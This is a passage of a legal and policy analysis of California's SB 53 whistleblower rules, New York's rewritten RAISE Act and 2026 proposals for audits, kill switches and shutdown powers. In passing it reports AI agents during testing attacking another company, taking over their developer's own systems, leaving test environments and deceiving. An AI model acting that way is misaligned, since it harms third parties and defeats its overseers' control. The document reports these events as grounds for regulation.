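Employees may also call the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. The law behind it requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. LawAI is therefore too pessimistic about the hotline when it writes that reports to outside authorities come with no guarantee of confidentiality.

Developers may not use a policy or contract to prevent these reports, which is a known problem in the industry. William Saunders, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told a US Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff would lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company. The Public Press objects that SB 53 does not address such clawbacks. The rule does not mention equity, but it would seem to forbid a contract that took away a covered employee's shares for writing to the attorney general. A company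 could still try to penalize public criticism, and the law does not specify whether covered employees keep these rights after leaving.

### The anonymous internal channel

A large frontier developer must also give covered employees a reasonable way to report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. Every month, it must update the person who made the report on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the report.

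The law does not say who should run the channel. LawAI points out that putting an in-house legal team in charge might discourage people from using it, because the team's duty is to the company. The law also does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to find out who made a report. If only 12 people work on a certain test and one of them reports a problem with it, a manager may easily work out who it was.

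Employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger or violation, but they are protected against retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI notes that an honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly, lose anonymity, and have no claim under the chapter if the company retaliated.

The channel might have helped in the Hugging Face case, though perhaps too late. A covered employee who thought that the warning signs of late May 2026 had not reached OpenAI's leaders could have reported them anonymously, and the company would have had to tell its directors. But with quarterly reports, the directors might not have heard until August, after the attack.

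### If a company retaliates

An employee who is dismissed after making a protected report can sue. The employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. This is a much higher standard than in most civil cases. A company could probably meet it with documents showing that it had decided to close the whole team before the report, but would have difficulty if it wrote its first critical review of the employee's performance a week after the report.

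A court can order temporary relief while the case continues if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rule. It must consider whether refusing relief would scare other covered employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. It does not prevent the company from disciplining the employee for something unrelated. If the employee wins, the court may make the company pay the employee's reasonable legal fees.

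The chapter is less clear about compensation. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, notes that the chapter does not mention back pay or compensatory or punitive damages, and expects litigation over what an employee can recover. LawAI assumes damages are available. The uncertainty matters most to employees who report a danger that breaks no law, because those who report a violation can also sue under California's general whistleblower statute.

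The state's penalties for retaliation are small, so an employee's lawsuit is a more serious threat to a company than a fine. SB 53's $1 million penalty does not apply to the whistleblower chapter, and LawAI puts the penalty under the Labor Code at up to $10,000 per violation. That maximum is 0.002% of revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as a large frontier developer.

### A risk assessor, an engineer and a contractor

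The general statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law to a government agency, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague who has authority to investigate or correct it. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees outside the covered group and creates many new violations they can report, such as hiding a critical safety incident or ignoring a published framework.

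The table applies both statutes to three people who work for the same large frontier developer, assuming that each has reasonable cause for concern and that the contractor is not legally an employee.

| What the person does | Risk assessor | Engineer on another team | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the attorney general that the company broke its framework | Protected under both statutes | Protected under section 1102.5 | Not protected |
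| Tells the attorney general about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Protected under the new chapter | Not protected | Not protected |
| Tells the attorney general about a danger to 40 people that breaks no law | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Uses the anonymous internal channel | Has a right to use it | Access uncertain | No right to use it |
| Tells a newspaper | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

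Suppose a company's risk assessor finds that a new model gives expert-level help with making a pathogen. Her managers decide to release it anyway. The company has promised only "appropriate" safeguards in its framework, so it is hard to say they have broken a rule. She can still take her results to the attorney general. She does not have to prove that more than 50 people will die, and she keeps her protection even if she is wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable.

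But her report may not stop the release. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken the law, and that Cal OES has no clear power to make the company change its plans.

The engineer works on billing software and is almost certainly not a covered employee. He learns from a colleague that the company skipped a biological-weapons test that its framework requires before every release. Because SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework, he can report the skipped test as a violation of law to the attorney general, Cal OES or his manager. If the company fires him for reporting it, the burden of proof shifts to the company as it does in the assessor's case.

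If the framework had not promised the test, the engineer could report only his fear that the model was dangerous, and neither statute would protect him. Luskin notes that California courts also let employees sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, but the engineer would have to persuade a court that his dismissal did. His protection therefore depends partly on how his employer wrote its framework. If a company makes only vague promises, the attorney general has less to enforce and most of its staff have less they can safely report. An engineer at a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue is in an even weaker position, because the company does not need a framework.

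The contractor is an outside expert the company hired for three weeks to red-team the model, which means trying to make it misbehave. He finds that the model gives the same help with pathogens that the assessor found, and he reports it to the attorney general. The company can end his contract and never hire him again without breaking either statute. Like any member of the public, he can also report a critical safety incident through the Cal OES portal, but the agency does not have to review his report.

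Contractors do have some legal protection. Federal trade-secret law protects anyone who discloses a secret to an official in confidence solely to report a suspected violation of law, so the company could not win a trade-secret suit over such a report. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company for a long period might also persuade a court that he is really an employee. Neither protection would be much help to someone on a three-week job who reports a danger that breaks no law.

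### Whether the protection is an "illusion"

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), a Public Press investigation, offers the harshest criticism of SB 53's whistleblower protections. It argues that the law excludes most people who work for AI companies and protects the rest only after harm has occurred or if they correctly predict a catastrophe. Its comparison table lists SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs.

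That entry is wrong. Winshell seems to have confused the definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires an injury, with the list of things an employee may report. The definition only helps determine who is a covered employee. A covered employee may report a danger from a catastrophic risk, which by definition has not yet caused the harm, or a violation of the law that has hurt nobody. When the newspaper asked Wiener whether protection applied before harm, he said he thought it would be "before or after", which was correct.

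Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The law requires reasonable cause, not proof, but her complaint has some merit. Nobody can reliably estimate whether a flaw in a model might kill 30 people or 300, and an employee has to decide whether to risk a career on that estimate.

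The article also gives too little weight to section 1102.5. The final law dropped the early drafts' special protection for employees outside safety roles who report lawful dangers, but section 1102.5 still protects them when they report any violation of SB 53. Most of what SB 53 prohibits was legal before 2026, so the law protects these employees more than before, though less than the early drafts would have.

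Business groups argued in 2025 that California's existing law already covered AI and that a special rule for one industry would cause confusion. They also wanted to protect only reports of illegal acts, arguing that researchers often disagree about what is risky. The Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads, and a California law for health care, already protect people who report dangers that may not be illegal. Those laws weaken the groups' case for requiring illegality, as well as Wiener's claim that SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect such reports.

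The criticism that the protections are illusory is most accurate for contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the Public Press. Before the final votes, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that the amendment left red-teamers and auditors unprotected. These workers are the most likely to find a dangerous ability that the company has missed, and section 1102.5 does not cover them either.

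Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the narrower wording, telling the newspaper that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protection unfairly. He said the sponsors also took seriously the companies' fears for their trade secrets and of being "dragged in public". This would be a good argument against protecting leaks to the press, but the chapter protects only reports to officials and to people inside the company. The law also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. If the legislature had extended both rules to contractors, a red-teamer could have warned the attorney general without revealing anything to a competitor.

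## New York's bill and the law it became

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had no whistleblower protections but was stricter than SB 53 in most other respects. Like California's SB 1047, it would have barred developers from deploying a model that was too dangerous. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it, and in March 2026 they replaced the whole text, mostly with wording from California's law.

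### What the legislature passed in June 2025

Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used the same computing threshold as SB 53, 10^26 operations, but it counted a model as a frontier model only if the computing also cost more than $100 million. The bill applied to any developer that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. Developers had to calculate the cost from average US cloud prices, so a company could not avoid the bill by using its own cheaper chips.

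The 2025 bill would have applied in full to a start-up with $80 million in revenue that spent $150 million of its investors' money on a training run of more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 mainly requires such a company to provide basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents. A company with $2 billion in revenue that trained its only model of that size for $90 million would have had no obligations under New York's bill, but SB 53 treats it as a large frontier developer. Because computing tends to get cheaper, the $100 million test would probably have excluded more such models over time.

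The bill also covered some models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A distilled model counted as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The San Francisco Public Press praised New York for including distilled models, but the duties fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million. A company that spent $6 million copying a rival's model, and nothing else on frontier models, would have been exempt. The clause mainly prevented a large developer from releasing a distilled version of its own frontier model without following the rules.

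New York's counterpart to catastrophic risk was "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. If another person used the model to do harm, it counted only if:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor;
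- the misuse was a reasonably foreseeable, probable consequence of them;
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

The Future of Privacy Forum rightly considered this narrower than SB 53. A developer could have argued that a terrorist attack was a possible but not a probable consequence of releasing its model.

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and implement a safety and security protocol, publish it, and put "appropriate safeguards" in place. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The developer could redact the published protocol, but the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask to read a version with only the redactions that federal law required.

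The bill's strongest provision barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Future of Privacy Forum misleadingly listed this ban under the heading of strict liability. Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful, while this ban depended on whether the risk was unreasonable. The bill also gave victims no new right to sue.

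The bill defined "deploy" more broadly than SB 53 does, including a developer's own use of a model, so the ban could have applied to a dangerous model that a company used only internally. But the bill exempted developing and evaluating models, which is when some of the riskiest internal use takes place. The exemption would probably have covered the tests during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

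Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the homeland security division. Besides critical harm itself, the bill listed four kinds of event:

- a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request;
- theft, escape or unauthorized access involving model weights;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of a model.

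Each incident was reportable only if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, but it did not have to have hurt anyone. If a foreign government stole the weights of a developer's best model, the developer would therefore have had a strong reason to report the theft immediately, which SB 53 does not require.

The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, and could have asked a court to stop the violation.

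SB 53 was stronger in some ways. New York's bill did not require a public report on each new model, and it prohibited false statements only if the developer made them knowingly and in connection with the required documents. Neither New York's bill nor the final version of SB 53 required independent audits.

### How Hochul got it rewritten

In New York, a governor who dislikes parts of a bill can negotiate "chapter amendments", which the legislature passes as a second bill after she signs the first. Hochul had until January 1, 2026 to decide on the RAISE Act. When Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, she had three months left and could use California's law as an alternative to work from.

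Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the bill's entire text with California's law or veto it (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Bores and Hochul then negotiated a compromise that used much of California's text but kept several of New York's provisions.

Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, the date also given in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. In an accompanying memorandum, she objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is a fair criticism of phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" and "unreasonable risk", although courts routinely apply similar standards in negligence cases. It does not explain the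 other cuts, since the right to read redacted passages and the $30 million fine were both quite specific.

Lawmakers introduced the Assembly version of the amendments on January 6, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Gounardes introduced the Senate version two days later. The Senate passed it on January 28 and the Assembly on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27 as chapter 96 of that year's laws, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

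The amending act moved the starting date to January 1, 2027. The original text was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. It seems to have been in force for eight days before the amendment replaced it, though there is no sign that anyone tried to enforce it.

Hochul is the only person publicly known to have demanded the changes. Technology investors and trade groups had taken an interest in the bill before she acted. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) presented the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's position that the proposals in California and New York risked violating the Constitution by imposing costs far outside those states that outweighed the local benefits. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had opposed SB 53, published *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier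 AI* in October 2025, while Hochul was still deciding. Neither publication shows what companies asked of her in private.

Bores negotiated the deal and Gounardes introduced the Senate bill that carried it out, so both sponsors accepted it. But if the alternative was a veto, they could have accepted the amended law as better than no law while still preferring their own bill.

### What California's wording replaced

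The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026) repealed the RAISE Act's original article and replaced it. The new definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident are California's, with small changes. The introductory findings also follow SB 53, including its mention of wildfire forecasting as a benefit of AI.

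The table compares the three texts.

| Subject | SB 53 | 2025 RAISE bill | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | As SB 53 |
| Smaller frontier developers | Basic facts about each model; incident reports | No duties | As SB 53 |
| Distilled models | Only above 10^26 operations | Covered if computing cost over $5 million | As SB 53 |
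| Scale of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | 100 or more, or at least $1 billion | As SB 53 |
| Dangerous models | No ban | No deployment at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Safety plan | Describes the developer's approach to ten subjects | Describes reasonable protections, with testing "in detail" | Describes "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten subjects |
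| Public report on each model | Required | Not required | Required |
| Incidents in which nobody is hurt | Mostly not reportable | Reportable if they show an increased risk | As SB 53 |
| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Officials' access to redacted passages | No express right | On request, unless federal law forbids it | No express right |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summaries to the state | No summaries, but some internal use counts as deployment | Confidential summaries to the state |
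| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
| State body | Cal OES | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | No | No | Every two years |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders to stop violations | Only in the whistleblower chapter | Yes | Not provided |
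| Start | January 1, 2026 | 90 days after signature | January 1, 2027 |

California's text made New York's bill stricter in some ways. Large developers must now report on each new model, comply with their own frameworks and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. Smaller frontier developers have some duties for the first time. The ban on false statements now covers careless ones and is no longer limited to statements about official documents. New York also adopted California's 24-hour deadline for warning an authority about imminent dangers.

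The losses matter more, because the 2025 bill would have required a company to keep an unreasonably dangerous model off the market, while the amended act only requires the company to follow its own framework. If tests showed that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the developer's framework had no rule against releasing such a model, the 2025 bill would have let the attorney general ask a court to block the release. Under the amended act, the developer could release the model as long as it honestly published its test results.

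### What New York kept and added

The 72-hour deadline is the best-known part of New York's bill to survive in the law, but it now applies to California's narrow list of incidents. The shorter deadline has no effect on incidents outside that list, which can include the theft of a model. It may still help in cases like OpenAI's, where evidence of deception emerged weeks after the attack, because the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe it has. If outside investigators later find evidence that an earlier event qualified, the developer would have three days from learning of that evidence to report it.

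New York's law, as written, requires more thorough frameworks than SB 53 does, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' framework requirements as identical. SB 53 requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires one that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" it. A company that publishes one framework for both states therefore has to meet New York's standard, and New York's attorney general has a better argument against a framework that promises only "appropriate" safeguards.

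The amended act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the agency that regulates New York's banks and insurers, to administer the law. Large frontier developers must share the office's costs, and each must file a disclosure statement with it before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and three contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years.

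The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed. California has no such list, which is partly why outsiders disagree about whom SB 53 covers. A developer could still fail to register, but its absence would be easy to notice.

A developer that does not file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs. The fines of up to $1 million that Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports alongside the registration duty come from a separate clause. The attorney general might be able to seek both penalties, because that clause covers a failure to transmit a required document and the daily fine is "in addition to any other penalty".

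Unlike any California agency under SB 53, the office may adopt rules to carry out the law and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. The act's examples include information after a critical safety incident and copies of developers' frameworks. The office could try to use this power to restore parts of the 2025 bill, such as by requiring developers to report stolen weights before anyone is hurt. Developers would probably object, reasonably, that the legislature had already chosen a narrower definition of an incident. But the word "additional" must mean that the office can ask for something the act does not already require.

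The office may also pass incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks to other government bodies. California's clause on sharing reports does not mention the summaries. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sharing confidential reports securely with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. California's officials could then learn about an unreleased model from New York even if the developer had told Cal OES very little.

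How useful these powers are will depend on the office's staff. The office hired its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1, 2027, to register. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

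### The prediction of September 2025

The San Francisco Public Press suggested that New York's bill "may have better withstood" the companies' lobbying, comparing the two states mainly on security incidents, trade secrets and fines. It was right about the bill on Hochul's desk, but New York lost its advantage on the first two within six months and kept little of its advantage on fines.

New York adopted SB 53's requirement of death or bodily injury for security incidents, which the newspaper had criticized. The final law dropped officials' right to read, on request, passages redacted to protect trade secrets. Maximum fines fell by 90%, so the three violations that could have cost a company $70 million under the 2025 bill can now cost at most $7 million, compared with $3 million in California. The law also dropped the bill's coverage of distilled models, which the newspaper had also praised.

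The prediction failed mainly because the newspaper compared a signed law with a bill that the governor could still change. Newsom's office had already negotiated over SB 53, while Hochul had yet to negotiate over the RAISE Act. The Future of Privacy Forum was more cautious that autumn, calling it a central question whether New York would amend its bill to match California's law.

The final law dropped the provisions that companies had most reason to dislike. That does not prove that lobbying caused the cuts, since Hochul may have believed that the bill was too vague, or that two different sets of rules would burden companies for little benefit.

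### A common standard or a ceiling

Without California's SB 53, Hochul might have vetoed the RAISE Act, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. She reportedly considered a veto, and SB 53 gave her a text that another large state had already enacted and that companies were preparing to follow. A company can now write one framework for both states.

California's approach has also spread. CSIS sees an emerging consensus in bills from five states, including Michigan and Massachusetts, that developers should publish and implement safety frameworks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the framework requirements in a proposed federal law, the Great American AI Act, closely track the state laws. Companies also have a harder time complaining of conflicting rules when several states use the same definitions. Shared definitions only partly answer the objection from Perault and Ramaswamy,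 who think Congress should govern the national AI market whether or not the states agree.

But SB 53 also gave Hochul a reason to refuse anything stronger. New York's legislature had passed its bill first, and that bill banned unreasonably dangerous deployments. Once California had enacted a weaker law, Hochul could sign a frontier AI law without accepting the ban. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's and added a better-equipped regulator, but none of the remaining differences between the two laws directly limits how dangerous a model a company may release.

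The evidence suggests that SB 53 limited how strict New York's law could become during the negotiations of late 2025. The best support is that Hochul reportedly offered California's text as the alternative to a veto. She might still have demanded similar cuts without SB 53, in which case California's law provided the wording but wasn't the reason for the cuts.

Illinois exceeded that ceiling in July 2026 by requiring independent audits. In September, Hochul said New York could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", and in November she said AI regulation would be a key topic of her next annual address to the legislature (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). That month Newsom also proposed rules that went well beyond SB 53, including mandatory outside oversight (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Both governors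 made their proposals after the attack on Hugging Face, so the proposals don't show that either would have accepted a stronger law in 2025.

### The case for starting with transparency

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favors free markets, compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bailey finds that all three center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and he calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point". His main reason is that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. He also values transparency laws for holding developers to their safety commitments.

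The argument about speed is persuasive against a law that lists particular tests or safeguards, since a test that catches dangerous behavior in one model may be useless for the next. It is less persuasive against the ban in New York's 2025 bill, which prescribed no technical method. A rule against unreasonable risk can stay the same while the evidence of what is reasonable changes. The ban's weakness was that developers could not know in advance which risks a court would find unreasonable.

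Enforcing developers' commitments achieves little when the commitments are vague. New York's requirement for detail may lead developers to commit to more, but they still decide what those commitments are.

Bailey's case for transparency also doesn't justify every cut that Hochul obtained. Two of the provisions cut, officials' right to read redacted passages and the duty to report dangerous events before anyone was hurt, would have made companies more transparent to the state. Neither would have told developers how to build or test a model, so they wouldn't have gone out of date as the technology changed.

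## Attempts to strengthen or override the law

New York and Illinois both went further than SB 53 in some respects in 2026, and by autumn Newsom wanted California to strengthen its law too. OpenAI had already asked for a stronger law in August, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In Washington, members of Congress spent much of the year drafting bills that would have stopped states from enforcing such laws, but by December the main proposals would have left stronger state laws in place.

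### OpenAI's request of August 2026

OpenAI's global affairs team published its request on LinkedIn on August 21. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, no other major developer had yet called for changes to SB 53. The company made two proposals:

- Developers should have to monitor frontier models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation.
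- Developers should have to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that a model cannot get around the company's internal controls.

OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information". This definition fits the attack on Hugging Face, but it leaves out cases where an agent takes over the developer's own computers, as OpenAI's agents also did. The cybersecurity proposal might cover those cases. The definition also seems to leave out an attack in which a model shuts down a hospital's network without exposing any data.

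SB 53's reporting rules already cover unreleased models, although The Next Web presents OpenAI's request as a way to bring models in training under the law. The law does not require developers to monitor for incidents or to report the many kinds that injure nobody. OpenAI asked for a monitoring requirement, but news accounts of its post do not mention any request to lower the threshold for reports. Under its proposal, a developer might therefore have to detect an attack like July's but not have to report it to Cal OES.

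The request was a clear change from 2025, when OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or international frameworks to satisfy state rules and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. It has since backed the New York and Illinois laws. It calls its strategy "reverse federalism": states adopt compatible rules while Congress debates, and those rules eventually become the national standard. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that this "seems kinda like normal federalism to me." Both the 2025 position and the newer one would leave OpenAI with a single set of rules to follow.

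Some observers suspected a commercial motive behind OpenAI's proposals. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who said the proposals could create a "moat" around established developers because newer ones would have to pay for more safety staff, monitoring technology and internal reviews. OpenAI had made a similar argument against regulation in its 2025 letter to Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." It now says its own new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

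The revenue threshold largely answers this objection. Start-ups would be exempt if the legislature imposed the new duties only on large frontier developers, and Kimura was partly concerned about what would happen if lawmakers later extended the duties to more companies. The rule could still favor OpenAI over other large developers, because OpenAI had already announced that it was monitoring all agents built on its Astra model. But a rule that helps OpenAI can also be a good one, and Kimura accepted that stronger protections might be necessary.

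Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, complained that some of the companies now asking for regulation were trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. Calvin found OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the request. He said the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers, so it helps to hear it from OpenAI.

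The legislature had only days left in its session, and SB 53 remained unchanged. On September 4, Wiener and the two lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois laws asked the companies to act without waiting for new legislation. They proposed a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, which the companies would negotiate among themselves and third parties would verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The three lawmakers said the framework would not replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

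### Newsom's order of September 2026

Newsom signed an executive order on AI safety on September 18. In the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he brought forward the deadlines for carrying out the audit laws he had signed that month. He also told the Government Operations Agency to consult national experts and Cal OES, and to advise him by November 16 on whether certain changes to state law would be feasible and effective. The changes included:

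- making large frontier developers host approved auditors in their laboratories for periodic audits;
- having outsiders verify frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the losses of control that companies had recently reported.

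Much of this comes from SB 1047, which would have required outside audits, the ability to shut a model down, and reports of some incidents in which nobody was hurt. Newsom did not ask about that bill's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, or about letting the attorney general seek damages for harm. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) calls the order a "change of tune" and notes that Newsom is a likely presidential candidate in 2028.

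Newsom can defend the change. He objected to SB 1047 partly because it did not rest on evidence about where AI was heading, and by September 2026 there was much more evidence. In the order, he cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and agents that had hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". Supporters of SB 1047 could reply that they had predicted such events, and that if he had signed the bill, California would have had some of these rules in place when the events happened.

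An executive order cannot impose any of these measures on a company, because a governor can direct state agencies but only a statute can give developers new duties, redefine a critical safety incident or create a penalty. SB 53 also does not let Cal OES widen the definition by regulation. If a developer's agents had broken into another company the day after Newsom signed the order, the same reporting rules would have applied as in July.

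### The November recommendations and the bills that followed

Newsom released the Government Operations Agency's advice as an 85-page report on November 18. Its expert advisers were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the main recommendations, which the table compares with the two earlier California texts.

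| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets safety standards | Developers, under a general duty of care and with state guidance | Developers | The state |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits | None required | Independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment |
| Shutting a model down | Developers must be able to do it | No duty | Developers must have verified shutdown plans, and the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
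| Incidents that injure nobody | Reportable if they increase the risk of critical harm | Mostly not reportable | Wider reporting |
| AI that designs its own successor | No specific rule | No specific rule | The state can cap its development and use |

The last row concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds a more powerful model without human input, and that model does the same. No earlier California text addressed it directly. The power to order an immediate shutdown also goes beyond SB 1047, which would have required the attorney general to ask a court for one.

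The recommendations would reverse SB 53's main choice, which was to let each company write its own safety rules. Developers would have less to gain from making weak safety commitments, but state officials would have to decide what is safe enough.

The baseline standards would apply to all AI companies, which addresses Newsom's 2024 complaint that SB 1047 ignored small but dangerous models. But he also complained that SB 1047 applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, and a baseline for every company could have the same fault unless the legislature adjusts it to the risk.

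Newsom's term was nearly over by then. On December 1 he said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, and that he planned another order to let agencies start their administrative work before the bills passed (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). He hoped for a special legislative session so that the new laws could take effect sooner, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably decide whether to call one. Becerra had called the report "a starting point" and promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

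When the new legislature met on December 7, lawmakers introduced a package that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, create safety standards, strengthen human oversight and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A moratorium would be stricter than the November recommendation to give the state the power to set a cap.

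### The yearly advice on definitions

Under SB 53, the Department of Technology gives yearly advice on the law's definitions of a frontier model and its developers, so that they keep up with the technology. The first advice is due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards. If a federal law or regulation defines one of these terms, the department must follow that definition as far as it is consistent with SB 53's purposes. Congress could therefore influence which companies SB 53 covers without overriding it.

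The procedure is slow. Suppose the department finds in January 2027 that a developer has built a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the current threshold, and recommends lowering it. If the legislature passed an ordinary bill that September, the change would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, a year after the recommendation. Lawmakers would need a two-thirds vote in each house to make it take effect immediately.

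The review also leaves out incident reports, audits and shutdown powers, so Newsom had to ask for separate advice on those subjects.

Americans for Responsible Innovation gave this weakness as one reason for opposing SB 53 as a national standard, saying the law "lacks updateability". It noted that California's legislature passes hundreds of separate bills a year, so the state can regularly fix an outdated definition. Congress passes far fewer, and a federal copy of SB 53 could stay out of date for much longer. The group would let federal agencies start the process of setting standards themselves.

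### Choices that officials can make under the present law

California can also strengthen or weaken SB 53 by how it carries out the law. In their November 2026 Carnegie Endowment study, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues identify three choices they expect to shape how the state manages AI risk for years: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how the state should sort information about incidents.

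Different officials control these choices. The legislature sets the thresholds for coverage, but officials still have to work out who meets them, and outside estimates of the number of large frontier developers range from one to eight. The attorney general can influence how detailed the frameworks are by choosing whether to sue over vague ones. Cal OES has to sort the incident reports, which will become much harder if the legislature widens the definition of an incident. It could investigate every report if it received two a year, but with 300 accounts of agents leaving their test environments, it would need a way to pick out the few that matter.

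Singer and colleagues say SB 53's "trust but verify" approach gives government bodies the power to verify what companies claim. That description is generous, since the law does not require audits. They still want California to go further by improving AI evaluation, ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and responding to the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

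Some of the people who worked on the study are now in a position to act on it. Michael Chen, one of its writers, has joined Cal OES, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead Newsom's working group, has joined Anthropic.

### How SB 53 treats federal law

Under one clause of SB 53, the law does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts, or overrides, it. This clause mostly restates the US Constitution, under which valid federal law prevails over state law. If Congress overrode one part of SB 53, such as its transparency report requirement, the rest would stay in force.

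SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal agency. If a Defense Department contract for a specialized model prohibited the developer from revealing what the model could do, the developer could leave that information out of its transparency report. It would still have to meet any duty that the contract did not make impossible.

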